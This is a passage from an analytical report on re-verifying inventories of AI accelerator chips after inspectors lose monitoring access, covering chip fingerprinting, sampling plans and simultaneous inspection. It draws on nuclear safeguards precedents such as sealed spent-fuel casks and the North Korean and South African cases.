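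**Bias and correlation** make different chips look alike. Bias means that the same value is more common on every chip. Correlation means that some bits can be predicted from others, so 256 bits contain much less than 256 bits of information. For example, 16 ring oscillators form 120 pairs to compare, but if A is faster than B and B is faster than C, comparing A with C adds no information. All 120 results together contain at most about 44 bits.

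With a 1-in-26,000 chance that any two chips look alike, about 19 of the roughly 500,000 pairs in a store of 1,000 chips would match. A host that could read the reference data and had tens of thousands of spare chips could also search among them for a convincing substitute.

**Firmware and software changes** affect timing fingerprints most. When Laor and colleagues tested their classifier on the next major version of Chrome, its accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Training the classifier on several versions restored its accuracy to about 90 per cent. The chip's workload can also matter. On the L40, a program trained to recognise individual cores while the chip was idle identified only 8.5 per cent correctly under load, but 91.4 per cent after recalibration. Inspectors should therefore keep the exact software and firmware they used for enrolment and repeat the test under the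 same load. If a host needs to update its firmware, inspectors should enrol the chips again before the host removes the old version.

The calculation doesn't carry over directly to timing fingerprints, because these aren't strings of independent bits. Only experiments can show how often two chips look alike. Twenty-four H200s give 276 pairs, and even if none of those pairs looked alike, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 90.

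### Repairs and replaced parts

After a repair, inspectors have to know whether a fingerprint belongs to the die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), the package that holds the die, or the board the package sits on.

| Trait | Power needed | Part it identifies | Survives a move to a new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | No | The part with the label | Only if the label is on the package |
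| Device key | Yes | The chip that stores the key | Yes, if the key is on the die |
| Start-up memory, delay circuits, core timing | Yes | Die | Probably, but a different power supply may shift it |
| Surface texture | No | Package | Yes, unless the repair damages the surface |
| X-ray of solder joints | No | The joints between package and board | No |

Laor and colleagues swapped parts between two computers whose graphics unit was part of the main processor. Their classifier still recognised each computer by its processor after they swapped the hard drives, and when they swapped the processors, the fingerprints moved with the processors. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint a computer's main processor by its timing. In a server of H100s, this would identify the host computer but not the H100s themselves.

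The register should treat the die as the chip, because the die provides the computing capacity. If inspectors recognised only boards, a host could remove the chip packages, solder dummies in their place and pass the check. A device key stored in a separate security chip on the board has the same weakness, because someone can move that chip to a different board.

Replacing memory affects some accelerators more than others. The L40's main memory is in separate chips on the board, which a repairer can replace. The cache delays that Alpay and Başaran measured depend on the die, so they should stay the same after the repair, but a test that reads main memory may give a different result. The H100's main memory is inside the package, so a workshop would normally replace the whole module. The register then has to record one chip leaving and another arriving, even if the server keeps its serial number.

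For any repair that involves more than fans and cables, inspectors should fingerprint the chip before and after the work and stay with the chip in between. If they miss the repair, they may not be able to tell whether a changed fingerprint comes from a new power regulator or a new chip.

### Clones and relayed answers

Nobody knows how to manufacture a second chip with the same random variations, but a cheat only has to reproduce the chip's answers. If every check uses the same test, the cheat can replay a recorded answer. Any fixed fingerprint, including a map of cache delays, has this weakness when the reading passes through equipment that the host controls. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent such replays, because inspectors enrol many seeds and use each one only once.

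A more capable cheat could build a software model of the chip. According to the 2012 talk on PUFs, software can imitate some of them once an attacker knows enough questions and answers. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't shown their own test is safe from this. They recommend several rounds of attacks by friendly experts and a stock of different tests, some of which the inspectorate keeps secret until it needs them.

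Relaying is simpler because it needs no imitation. A decoy in the store passes the inspector's question to the real chip elsewhere and returns that chip's answer. A device key offers no protection, since the real chip produces a genuine signature. Remote inspectors can only limit the reply time, which is difficult when the test takes 2.9 seconds. A variation of 10 milliseconds in the running time, or 0.3 per cent, could mask the signal delay from a real chip up to 1,000 kilometres away, by the earlier calculation. A host could gain more time by running the chip faster than normal.

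Inspectors on site have a much easier task. They can put the chip in their own test server, disconnect the server from every network and work in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A relay would then need a hidden transmitter that can get a signal through the shielding. It is therefore worth sending inspectors to the storage site after a serious break, even if the chips could be tested remotely.

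### A matching chip may still have been used or altered

If the chips from crate 6 match their records, inspectors can again treat them as the same chips, but the match is no evidence of whether anyone used them. A good fingerprint has to stay the same while the chip works, as the L40's did during an hour at full load, so the more reliable a fingerprint is, the less it can show about use. Ageing is a partial exception. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) uses the drift that ageing causes in start-up memory to spot second-hand chips, but a later section explains why traces of past use are of limited help to an inspectorate.

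A match also can't show that nobody altered the chip. New firmware or a small device soldered to the board doesn't change the variations in the silicon. An alteration may shift a timing fingerprint, but an ordinary software update can do the same. Inspectors have to check for alterations separately, by comparing the firmware with the manufacturer's version and by looking for added parts, with X-rays if necessary. The firmware report signed with a device key helps as long as nobody has extracted the key. Aarne and Petrie would select chips at random and inspect them for signs of tampering, because they don't expect the first protective enclosures to withstand an owner with unrestricted access.

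## How is an inventory checked again after a break?

Inspectors can check the 40 chips in one crate in a few days, but a break can affect a whole store. Suppose a host shuts inspectors out of a store of 10,000 H100s for ten days. When they return, they find the cameras off and the seals cut on all 250 crates. They can no longer rely on any earlier finding about these chips, so they have to take the inventory again.

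### The procedure

1. Stop all movement of chips into, out of and within the store.
2. Fit new seals and cameras.
3. Obtain a fresh declaration from the host of what the store holds.
4. Compare the declaration with the last verified register.
5. Count every chip.
6. Identify the chips by their fingerprints.
7. Test whether the chips work and whether anyone has altered them.
8. Resolve the discrepancies.
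9. Declare a new baseline.

The freeze and the new seals come first because they end the monitoring gap. Testing may take weeks, but the host can't remove anything more in the meantime without leaving evidence. The simplest rule for lorries already on the road is to let them finish their journey, seal the load on arrival, and fix an hour after which every chip belongs to one site only. Otherwise a chip in transit could appear in two inventories or in neither.

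The host should make its declaration before inspectors start counting, so that it can't adjust its figures to fit what they find. Inspectors then work out how many chips the store should hold. If the last verified register listed 9,880 chips, and since then 200 have arrived, 60 have left and the inspectorate has certified the destruction of 20, there should be 10,000. If the host declares 9,990, inspectors know before they count that it has ten chips to explain. If it declares nothing, as Iran did after the Cairo agreement, inspectors can still compare their count with the register.

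Many discrepancies will have ordinary explanations, such as a mistyped serial number or a server in the wrong crate. The new baseline should list any that remain unresolved. If inspectors recorded only the lower count, the inventory would look correct even though the host had not accounted for the missing chips. The baseline should also be dated, because it describes the store only from then on (a later section covers what it can't restore).

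### How many chips to test

Counting chips is quick, but a thorough test for alteration may take an hour per chip, so inspectors will want to test a random sample. The sample's size depends on how many false chips (missing, replaced or altered) they need to be able to detect.

If a store holds N chips and inspectors test n of them at random, any particular false chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If there are d false chips, all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. This is slightly too high, because each false chip outside the sample leaves one place fewer there for the others. Replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2 corrects for most of the error. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing every false chip, they therefore need a sample of about

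n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

The table applies this to the store of 10,000 chips. The last column shows how long the false chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would take to perform 10^23 operations, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

| False chips | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Sample for a 50% chance | Time to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
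| 1,000 | 28 | 7 | 3 days |
| 100 | 294 | 69 | 29 days |
| 16 | 1,706 | 424 | 6 months |
| 1 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 8 years |

Sampling is a very efficient way to detect a large theft, but it is almost useless for detecting the loss of a single chip. The choice of d should therefore depend on how many missing chips the agreement can tolerate. Sixteen is the natural choice under the draft, which lets anyone keep that many H100s outside declared facilities. Planning for 100 instead takes about a sixth of the work, but it raises the risk of missing a theft of, say, 50 chips, which could reach the limit in two months.

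Aarne and Petrie suggest a much smaller sample for the security hardware they propose. They would test about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. (Their footnote mislabels the formula for this as the chance that the sample contains no compromised devices, when it gives the chance that the sample contains at least one.) At the same rate, 100 compromised devices would have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, and 16 would have a 98 per cent chance. That may be acceptable in a factory, where overseers watch production and automated tests cover every security processor. After a break, inspectors no longer have the equivalent of those other checks, so one in 1,000 is far too few.

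All these figures assume that the test recognises every false chip in the sample. If it misses one in five, the sample needed when 100 chips are false grows from 294 to about 367, and when only one chip is false, no sample can give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors could measure the error rate by having colleagues hide prepared fakes in a practice store. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for factories. They would ask outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise production and would reward those who succeeded.

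If inspectors test 294 chips and find nothing wrong, they can say that the sample would probably have included at least one false chip if the store had 100 of them. That result doesn't justify saying they are 95 per cent sure the store has no false chips. If they do find a false chip, they should test the rest of the store.

### Count everything, test some

The table below compares four plans for the same store. It assumes that counting takes one minute per chip, including opening the crates, and that a full test takes an hour and never fails.

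| Plan | Inspector-hours | Chance of noticing one empty slot | Chance of noticing 16 good dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every chip | 167 | 100% | 0% |
| Test 1,706 at random | 1,706 | 17% | 95% |
| Count every chip and test 1,706 | 1,873 | 100% | 95% |
| Test every chip | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Adding the count to the sample costs a tenth more and fixes the sample's biggest weakness, which is that it can miss a small theft. It also makes cheating harder, because the host now has to put a convincing fake in every empty slot. Without the sample, a box of the right shape would be enough to pass the count.

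The combination also gives early results. Twelve inspectors working eight hours a day would finish the count in under two days. If they then tested the sample in random order, they would have tested 294 chips about three days later, enough to give some evidence about whether 100 chips had been stolen. Testing the whole sample would take 18 days. Early results matter because the tolerable gap for a store of this size was only about 4 days, and any chips removed before the freeze may already be running elsewhere.

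Inspectors have to draw the sample chip by chip. Picking 212 whole servers, which hold 1,696 chips, would be more convenient, but a host could then cut the chance of finding any of the 16 dummies from 95 to 31 per cent by putting them all in two servers. The drawback of drawing individual chips is that the 1,706 chips needed would be spread over about 970 of the 1,250 servers.

If inspectors have to start most of the servers anyway, they may as well run the quick tests on every chip. Starting all 1,250 servers would take 417 hours at 20 minutes each, and a function test and a timing fingerprint would add little time. Inspectors could then limit slow work, such as X-rays and a search for added parts, to the sample. Aarne and Petrie likewise reserve their most expensive step, detailed imaging, for a random part of an already small sample. Testing every chip this way depends on timing fingerprints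 still matching after storage, which nobody has yet shown.

Neither side should be able to influence which items are selected for checking. A host that knew the list in advance would put its genuine chips in those places, while the host may suspect inspectors of choosing the servers they are most curious about. Each side could secretly write down a random number, and they could then reveal both numbers at the same time and use the sum to generate the list. They should do this after the count and keep each crate sealed until it is due to be checked.

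Seals that pass examination reduce the amount of rechecking. If the seals on 150 of the 250 crates had passed, only 4,000 chips would need checking again, and the sample needed to detect 16 false chips would fall from 1,706 to 682.

### Dummies, borrowed chips and simultaneous inspection

Different tests catch different fakes. An empty case passes a count but fails when an inspector tries to switch it on. A working H100 from somewhere else passes both tests, and only a check of its fingerprint can expose it. For each test, d is therefore the number of fakes that can pass the easier tests, and the host decides how many of those to make.

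Borrowing can defeat the calculation. Suppose a host has ten stores that should hold 1,000 chips each, and has secretly removed 100 from one of them. If inspectors visit the stores one after another, the host can move 100 genuine chips between stores ahead of them, so that each store has its full 1,000 on the day it is counted. A bigger sample doesn't help if inspectors only check that the chips are genuine and working, because every chip in the store would pass.

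Fingerprints make this harder, since the borrowed chips are on another store's list, but a small sample might miss them.

The more reliable remedy is simultaneous inspection, in which teams arrive at all ten stores at once. Only the sealing has to be simultaneous. Two inspectors at each store could seal the doors within the same few hours, and one larger team could then count the chips at each store over the following weeks. Every store has to be sealed before the host could pack chips at one store and deliver them to another. If the move would take 12 hours, the teams could start six hours apart.

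A simultaneous freeze also lets inspectors treat the ten stores as one population of 10,000 chips. If 100 of those chips are false, a sample of 294, about 29 per store, has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however the host has distributed them. If inspectors treated each store separately and wanted the same chance of finding at least one of ten false chips in each, they would need to sample 258 per store, or 2,580 in all.

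A break at one store often needn't halt business at the nine others. If the seals and cameras at a store have worked throughout, any lending of chips would have left a trace, so inspectors can leave that store alone. In a working data centre, they would only have to stop chips from entering or leaving, and the chips could go on computing. But freezing declared stores doesn't prevent the host from borrowing chips from an undeclared stock or from the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors can detect those chips only by identifying them.

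### Spent fuel in sealed casks

The closest nuclear precedent is used reactor fuel. After some years in a cooling pool, bundles of fuel rods called assemblies go into dry storage casks, thick-walled containers about three metres wide and five metres high that typically hold 20 to 30 assemblies each. Inspectors seal the lids. *Muography of spent fuel containers for Safeguards purposes*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, reports that such stores regularly have at least two layers of containment and surveillance. These layers have proved very reliable, but the paper calls the options for checking the fuel again if they fail "currently not satisfactory".

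Inspectors can't simply open a sealed cask of spent nuclear fuel to check what is inside. *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (Durham, Poulson and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a seal corrodes or breaks, the cask has to return to a pool where staff can open it safely. This is expensive and disrupts the plant. *Developing a Unique Identification Method for Used Fuel Storage Casks* adds that inspectors could receive a significant radiation dose. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a cask without opening it.

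One approach is to record the radiation that leaks through a cask's wall and compare it with a later reading. In a week of measurements on six casks at Idaho National Laboratory, the readings differed between types of cask but weren't distinctive enough to tell apart casks of the same type. *The Feasibility of Cask "Fingerprinting" as a Spent-Fuel, Dry-Storage Cask Safeguards Technique* attributes this to the imaging equipment of the time rather than to the approach itself.

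*Initial Measurements of BN-350 Spent Fuel in Dry Storage Casks* (Santi, Browne and colleagues, 2010) describes a later project in Kazakhstan that had the more modest aim of telling whether a cask had lost about one of its eight canisters of fuel. The team measured neutrons at four marked places around each cask and archived the results for comparison. Putting the detector back in the same place introduced an error of only 1 to 2 per cent, but the readings for a number of casks differed considerably from the simulated pattern.

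Their work also shows how haste can weaken a baseline. In the first round they had no time to measure background radiation at the storage pad, so they used figures from inside the reactor building, 2.5 and 4.1 counts a second for the two halves of the detector. In the second round, months later, they measured 6.4 outside near the pad. Neighbouring casks also emit neutrons, which the detector's outer half was meant to subtract. *Re-Establishment of the Continuity of Knowledge in the Safeguards of Interim Storages* found that a neutron fingerprint could work for a German type of cask, but only in simulations that left out neighbouring casks.

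A fingerprint helps only if the cask was measured before the break. For casks that weren't, *Verification of spent fuel inside dry storage casks using fast neutrons* (Ham, Sitaraman and Kerr, 2019) proposes mapping the fast neutrons above the cask and looking for departures from the typical image. Missing assemblies caused such departures in the paper's simulations.

Muon measurements have produced more evidence from real casks. Muons form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere, and they can pass through a loaded cask. Uranium deflects them more than steel or concrete does, so detectors on either side of the cask can show roughly where the fuel is. In 2016 Durham and colleagues tested this on a cask in Idaho with 18 of its 24 positions filled. Where three assemblies were missing from one column, the deflection was seven standard deviations below that expected for a full cask, which is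 overwhelming evidence. Where one was missing, it was 2.3 standard deviations below, enough to justify a longer measurement but not an accusation. The work took about 90 days, and wind shook a detector so badly that the team had to discard the data for one column.

That trial involved empty positions, but a European project tested dummies in early 2023 at a store in Grafenrheinfeld, Germany. It measured one full cask and one in which three dummies had replaced fuel (Bonomi, Andreetto and colleagues, 2023, *Muon tomography for re-verification of spent fuel casks*). BGZ, the company that runs the store, reports in *MuTomCa* that the dummies could be recognised. But only one of the two methods of turning the data into an image has clearly succeeded. *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto, Aymanns and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from the method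 based on the share of muons that the cask absorbed. The method based on deflection performed significantly differently on real data than in simulations.

The need will grow more urgent as countries start to bury their spent fuel. *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2019) notes that a check just before burial is the last chance to test what a state has declared.

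### What it costs to open the crates

Chip inspectors can avoid most of this trouble, because a crate of servers can be opened safely without a pool. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 1,873 hours for a full count and a sample of 1,706 would cost about $375,000. The 10,000 chips are worth over $300 million at the draft's 2025 price. Inspectors could first weigh or X-ray the closed crates to look for empty slots, but that would be a weaker check than the muon test at Grafenrheinfeld. The dummy assemblies there were less dense than real ones because they contained no fuel, whereas a chip smuggler can substitute a broken H100 with the same weight and shape as a working one.

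Opening a crate gives someone a chance to tamper with the servers, as at a border post, so the host and inspectors should both be present. In a working data centre, the host also loses computing time. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, shutting down 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day, which is more than the inspectors cost, so it makes sense to take a few servers out of service at a time.

The host may worry more about its secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement, and their draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility. Stored chips are less sensitive than working ones, since a chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. But the servers' drives may still hold a company's models or its customers' data, so the host should remove them before the servers go into storage, or at least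 before inspectors start the servers. The layout of a working cluster can be revealing too, and inspectors can't avoid seeing some of it.

The inspectors' own test equipment is harder to agree on. The host will fear that the equipment copies more than fingerprints, but inspectors can't let the host search it once it contains their reference data. Inspectors could bring two identical test servers without the data and let the host choose one to take apart. They would then load the data onto the other server, keep it under joint guard, and have it report only whether each chip passed. Afterward, they could erase its memory in front of the host and leave the server behind.

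## What can a new baseline not restore?

Suppose a host keeps inspectors out of a store of 10,000 H100s for 30 days. When the inspectors return, they count 10,000 chips, every fingerprint they check matches its record, and no test finds an alteration. Even with this best possible result, the new baseline they declare only describes the store on that day. Their knowledge before the gap also covered what had happened to the chips over time, and a recount can't restore that.

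### The five claims after a successful recount

A new count fully restores the claim that all the declared chips are present, because that claim is about the day of the count. The count doesn't establish that the chips were there the day before.

Inspectors can also restore the claim that these are the **same chips**, provided that they fingerprinted the chips before the gap. If they fingerprinted only a sample, the claim is only as strong as the sample allows. If nobody fingerprinted the chips before the gap, doing so now can't restore the claim.

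After a break, inspectors can again claim that nobody has altered the chips only to the extent that their tests would detect a change. A firmware comparison and an X-ray might both miss a small change inside the chip package, for example. The baseline should therefore list which tests inspectors ran and on how many chips, instead of calling the chips unaltered. The parties can also rely less on this claim. Aarne and Petrie want chips to carry a security processor that reports on how the chips are used, and they list secret tampering inside a known data centre as one way to defeat it. After a gap, an inspectorate could disregard such reports from the affected chips and keep those chips switched off.

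The recount cannot show whether anyone used the chips during the 30-day gap, because used and idle chips pass the same tests. Once inspectors fit new seals, they can again support the claim that nobody is using the chips, so the register should mark that claim as unsupported for those 30 days.

The count also provides no evidence about **undeclared chips** elsewhere. If inspectors lost sight of only one storage site, the risk of such chips is hardly greater than before. But if the host also barred inspectors from its chip factories, it may now have chips that no outsider has counted.

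### Stocks and histories

Inspectors can measure a known stock again if they find it. Unobserved production is harder to deal with, because it leaves no total to check the stock against. A simple equation shows why:

F + H = S + P

The number of chips the host has hidden is H = S + P − F, where S is the last verified stock, P is what the host has made or acquired since, less any lawful losses, and F is what inspectors find. Inspectors who watched production know S and P, so they can calculate H once they have counted F. Otherwise P and H are both unknown, and further counting can't determine either.

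Suppose a country's register listed 200,000 chips before its packaging plants went unmonitored for a year. The country then declares that it made 50,000 more during that year, and inspectors find 250,000. Their count matches the register plus the declaration, but it would also match if the country had made 80,000 chips and hidden 30,000 of them.

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over both Iran's highly enriched uranium and its centrifuges, but it has a figure only for the uranium. If inspectors found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, they would know to ask about the other 40.9, assuming that Iran has enriched no more since.

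A rough estimate of production may not be good enough either. Ruhe (2026) writes for JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. In *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran*, he infers from Iran's announcements in late 2024 that it had about 7,000 more advanced centrifuges ready to install. He calculates that 5 per cent of them, or 350, could turn 60 per cent enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about two weeks. An estimate of Iran's total number of centrifuges that was wrong by less than 2 per cent could miss that many.

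In 2022 the IAEA said it would need access to extensive records, among other things, to establish a new baseline of centrifuge manufacturing (The Cipher Brief, 2022). If Iran had released its recordings, inspectors would also have had to review about a year and a half of video. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, saw a significant risk that the picture would be incomplete even after that kind of work (The Star, *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots*, 2025).

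The history of how chips were used is harder to recover than the history of production. Someone may eventually find a hidden centrifuge, but a finished computation leaves only its results, which the host can store anywhere.

### Thirty days with 10,000 chips

At the speed assumed for the gap calculation, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. That is ten times the limit that the draft by Scher and colleagues sets for a training run, and 100 times its limit for further training of an existing model. At the draft's higher estimate of chip speed, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^25.

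These figures are upper limits. The chips may have done nothing at all, and inspectors who find them in their crates cannot tell where the true figure lies between zero and the limit.

If the host did train a model, recovering the chips doesn't recover the model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Even if the host surrendered one copy and deleted another in front of inspectors, they couldn't know whether a third existed. Scher describes AI systems as "trivially copyable" and much harder to detect than human researchers.

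Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. The same terabyte would fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and the draft lets anyone keep that many outside declared facilities. So the host could return all 10,000 chips, accept permanent seals on them and go on using what they had produced.

### Evidence about the gap

Inspectors can still try to work out what happened while they were away.

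| Evidence | What it could show | How a host could dispute or falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output and sales records | How many chips exist beyond those on the register | Understate output, or record working chips as scrap |
| Electricity data | Whether a site drew enough power for a long run | Attribute the load to lawful work, or use its own generators |
| Usage counters | Hours of operation since the last reading | Reset the counter or replace the part that holds it |
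| Wear | Heavy use over a long period | Attribute the wear to lawful use before storage |
| Network records | Large transfers of data, or traffic between sites | Delete the logs, or carry the data out on a drive |
| Interviews | What staff did and who told them to | Coach or threaten staff, or offer only those who know nothing |
| Intelligence | A hidden site, a purchase or an order | Call it a fabrication, since the accuser may have to protect its source |

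Factory records are the best evidence about undeclared chips, because suppliers and customers in other countries hold matching records. Their weakness is yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Suppose a factory processed 1,000 wafers with 60 chips on each. If its true yield was 70 per cent, it made 42,000 working chips, but a host that reported 65 per cent would declare only 39,000 and could hide the other 3,000. To rule this out, inspectors would have to watch the factory test its chips and destroy the rejects, which they can't do for past years.

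Electricity data can answer the narrower question of whether anyone ran the chips on grid power at the store. Running 10,000 H100s at full power for 30 days takes about 5 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. An independent grid operator's records would rule this out if they showed that the store used only enough electricity for its lights, but the chips could still have run somewhere else. At a data centre that normally draws 7 megawatts for lawful work, a forbidden run could replace that work without changing the electricity bill.

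Wear is weak evidence that a chip was secretly used in storage. Researchers have used ageing in start-up memory to spot second-hand chips, but an H100 that worked lawfully for two years before storage is already worn, and a month of secret use adds little. If its memory could be read and aged like that of the Arduino boards in the two-year test, a month of use would change about 0.2 bits of a 256-bit fingerprint on average, while repeated readings of one chip vary by about 5 bits. Averaging over 10,000 chips could in principle reveal a shift that small, but a slightly warmer room might cause the same shift, so the host would have an innocent explanation.

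A counter would avoid this problem if the chip's designers built it in. Aarne and Petrie's security processor is meant to make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. Inspectors could read a one-way counter before the crates close and again after a gap. To hide its use of the chips, a host would then have to break into the processor on each chip it used, without leaving damage that a later inspection would find. Existing H100s have no counter that an inspectorate could rely on. Many storage drives count their hours of operation, but the host should have removed the servers' drives before storage, and it could run the chips with other drives.

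People may provide better evidence than the hardware. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search can find written records, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff. He also suggests paying whistleblowers. One American programme for financial offences gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

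Rewards for information can cause problems for inspectors. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran replied that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the United States, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had to write to Iran about protecting confidential information. A chip inspectorate should bar its staff from claiming such rewards.

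Another of Scher's methods is to test AI models for capabilities that their developers' declared computing power and research can't explain. This could expose a model trained in a gap if the host later released it or let inspectors examine it, but not if the host kept it secret.

Most of this evidence is more useful for proving that a training run took place than for ruling one out. A single engineer with a copy of the training log could establish that a run happened, but denials from 50 engineers would leave the question open, since the host may have kept them out of the project.

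### North Korea's fuel rods

The IAEA had to reconstruct nuclear histories in two countries in the early 1990s, with very different results. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods (Albright, *North Korean Plutonium Production*, 1994), far too little for a bomb. But when the agency analysed samples, the plutonium in one waste tank didn't match that in another, as Albright explained in a presentation. By early 1993 the agency was convinced that North Korea had separated more than it admitted.

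The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea claimed was the reactor's first core. If so, the rods would show the effects of the reactor's whole working life, rather than the smaller effects expected if North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel and extracted plutonium from the original rods. How much a rod changes also depends on its position, so inspectors needed to select particular rods and know where each had been.

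North Korea began unloading the reactor in May 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, warned that the chance to select and secure rods for later measurement would be lost "within days". In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea answered that its method left later measurement technically possible. It was unloading the fuel channels in sequence and putting 40 rods from four channels into each basket.

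Inspectors could still have measured later how long a rod had been in use, but they would have had to take the operator's word for its position. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that North Korea had removed all the rods without letting the IAEA verify independently where they had been (Hansard (1994)). The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* states that the hasty unloading prevented checks that could have clarified the core's history.

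Inspectors could still have counted every rod. Years later, the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* reported that North Korea might have produced another 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium in the early 1990s, but that nobody had enough evidence to prove or disprove it.

### South Africa's records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons. The IAEA then had to verify that the country's first declaration was complete, even though a plant that made highly enriched uranium had run for about 15 years without inspections.

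States have to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors compared production figures with transfers between plants, operating logs and electricity use. Electricity records were available only from 1980. The inspectors also tried to check whether the uranium-235 entering the plant equalled the amount leaving it. The figures didn't match, possibly because the plant had never carefully measured its depleted uranium, which managers thought had little value.

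The inspectors went back to the records and studied individual periods of operation and shutdown, which substantially reduced the discrepancy. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the calculated amount was consistent with the declared amount. A speaker in a training video from PNNL, an American government laboratory, calls it extremely fortunate that the South Africans had kept such detailed records.

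Even this reconstruction was incomplete. South Africa wouldn't show inspectors the shipping documents for some imported uranium, because it wanted to protect its suppliers. It had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme. By 23 March 1993, the day before President de Klerk publicly revealed that programme, officials had destroyed most of the classified documents.

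Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the inspectors' first report, in September 1992, mentioned no sign of a weapons programme. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed that the air force said it used for storage, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had drilled two shafts there in the 1970s for a test, but inspectors visiting years later had little idea of this until the government chose to tell them.

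South Africa's records were persuasive partly because staff had made them to run a plant and control its finances, long before anyone planned to show them to inspectors. Thousands of such records are hard to forge consistently. A chip host that has shut inspectors out for a month knows they will ask for its logs, and it would have to falsify only that month's entries. Older records, and those kept by power companies and suppliers, are therefore stronger evidence than anything the host produces about the gap.

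North Korea's case is a reason to collect evidence quickly. Servers may overwrite their logs after a few weeks, and staff leave. When inspectors freeze the movement of chips after a break, they should also stop records from being deleted.

### Does a new baseline reward the violator?

One objection to accepting a new baseline is that it leaves the gap unexplained. A host could exclude inspectors for a month, train a model, return the chips and start again with a clean register. It would face little consequence beyond a recount, and other hosts would notice.

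Ruhe makes a similar case about Iran, arguing that the 2015 deal "did not resolve, but merely foreclosed" the IAEA's questions about past weapons work. He quotes the Obama White House's statement that it had "already made our judgment about the past". After Israel seized Iranian archives in 2018, inspectors followed leads from them and found traces of man-made uranium at undeclared sites. Ruhe wants Iran to declare its whole programme, past and present, and let inspectors check it before the United States begins negotiating.

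The opposing argument is that refusing a new baseline recovers no lost knowledge and lets the gap grow. Each day without inspectors, 10,000 H100s can perform another 3.5 × 10^23 operations, more than three times the draft's limit for further training of an existing model. The IAEA told its Board in September 2025 that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about it. Grossi has since asked Iran to take gradual steps rather than give a full accounting first. Ruhe himself thinks a settlement on his terms is highly unlikely and concedes that more air strikes could reduce the uncertainty but not resolve it.

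The case for taking the baseline quickly seems stronger for chips, because evidence of their use fades fast and they can be put back to work at any time. The objection that a clean register would be a reward still holds. But a baseline records what inspectors found on a certain date. It doesn't have to include a finding that nothing happened before then, and the parties can accept it without forgiving anything.

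### Carrying the gap forward

One compromise is to postpone the argument about the past. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and was promised two new reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. It had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only after a significant part of the reactor project was complete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The freeze later broke down with questions about the past still unsettled. A chip agreement that postpones judgement about the past should at least require the logs to be secured and the staff to be interviewed straight away.

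The parties could also record the gap as an uncertainty. For the store of 10,000 chips, the entry might read: "Inspectors had no reliable observation of the chips for 30 days. The chips could have performed between zero and 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. There is no evidence of whether they were used." The inspectorate would add the 300,000 chip-days to its running total for that host.

An entry like this gives the host a reason to help. Suppose the host produces authentic meter readings showing that the store had no power, so the chips would have had to travel to be used. If the journey and installation took four days each way, 22 days would remain, and at the lower speed the ceiling would fall from 10^25 to about 7.6 × 10^24. If the host could also prove that no site was ready and that installation would have taken 14 days, only nine days would remain, enough for about 3 × 10^24.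 That is still three times the limit, so the evidence would reduce the uncertainty but not clear the host.

Tighter monitoring should then address what the host may have gained. More frequent visits to the sealed store would make another gap less likely, but would not restrict the use of a model the host may already have. To do that, the inspectorate could allow the host's monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher lists this measure but warns that the methods for enforcing it are still weak. The inspectorate could also lower the number of chips this host may keep outside declared facilities from 16 to, say, four, which would make it harder to lawfully run a large model in secret.

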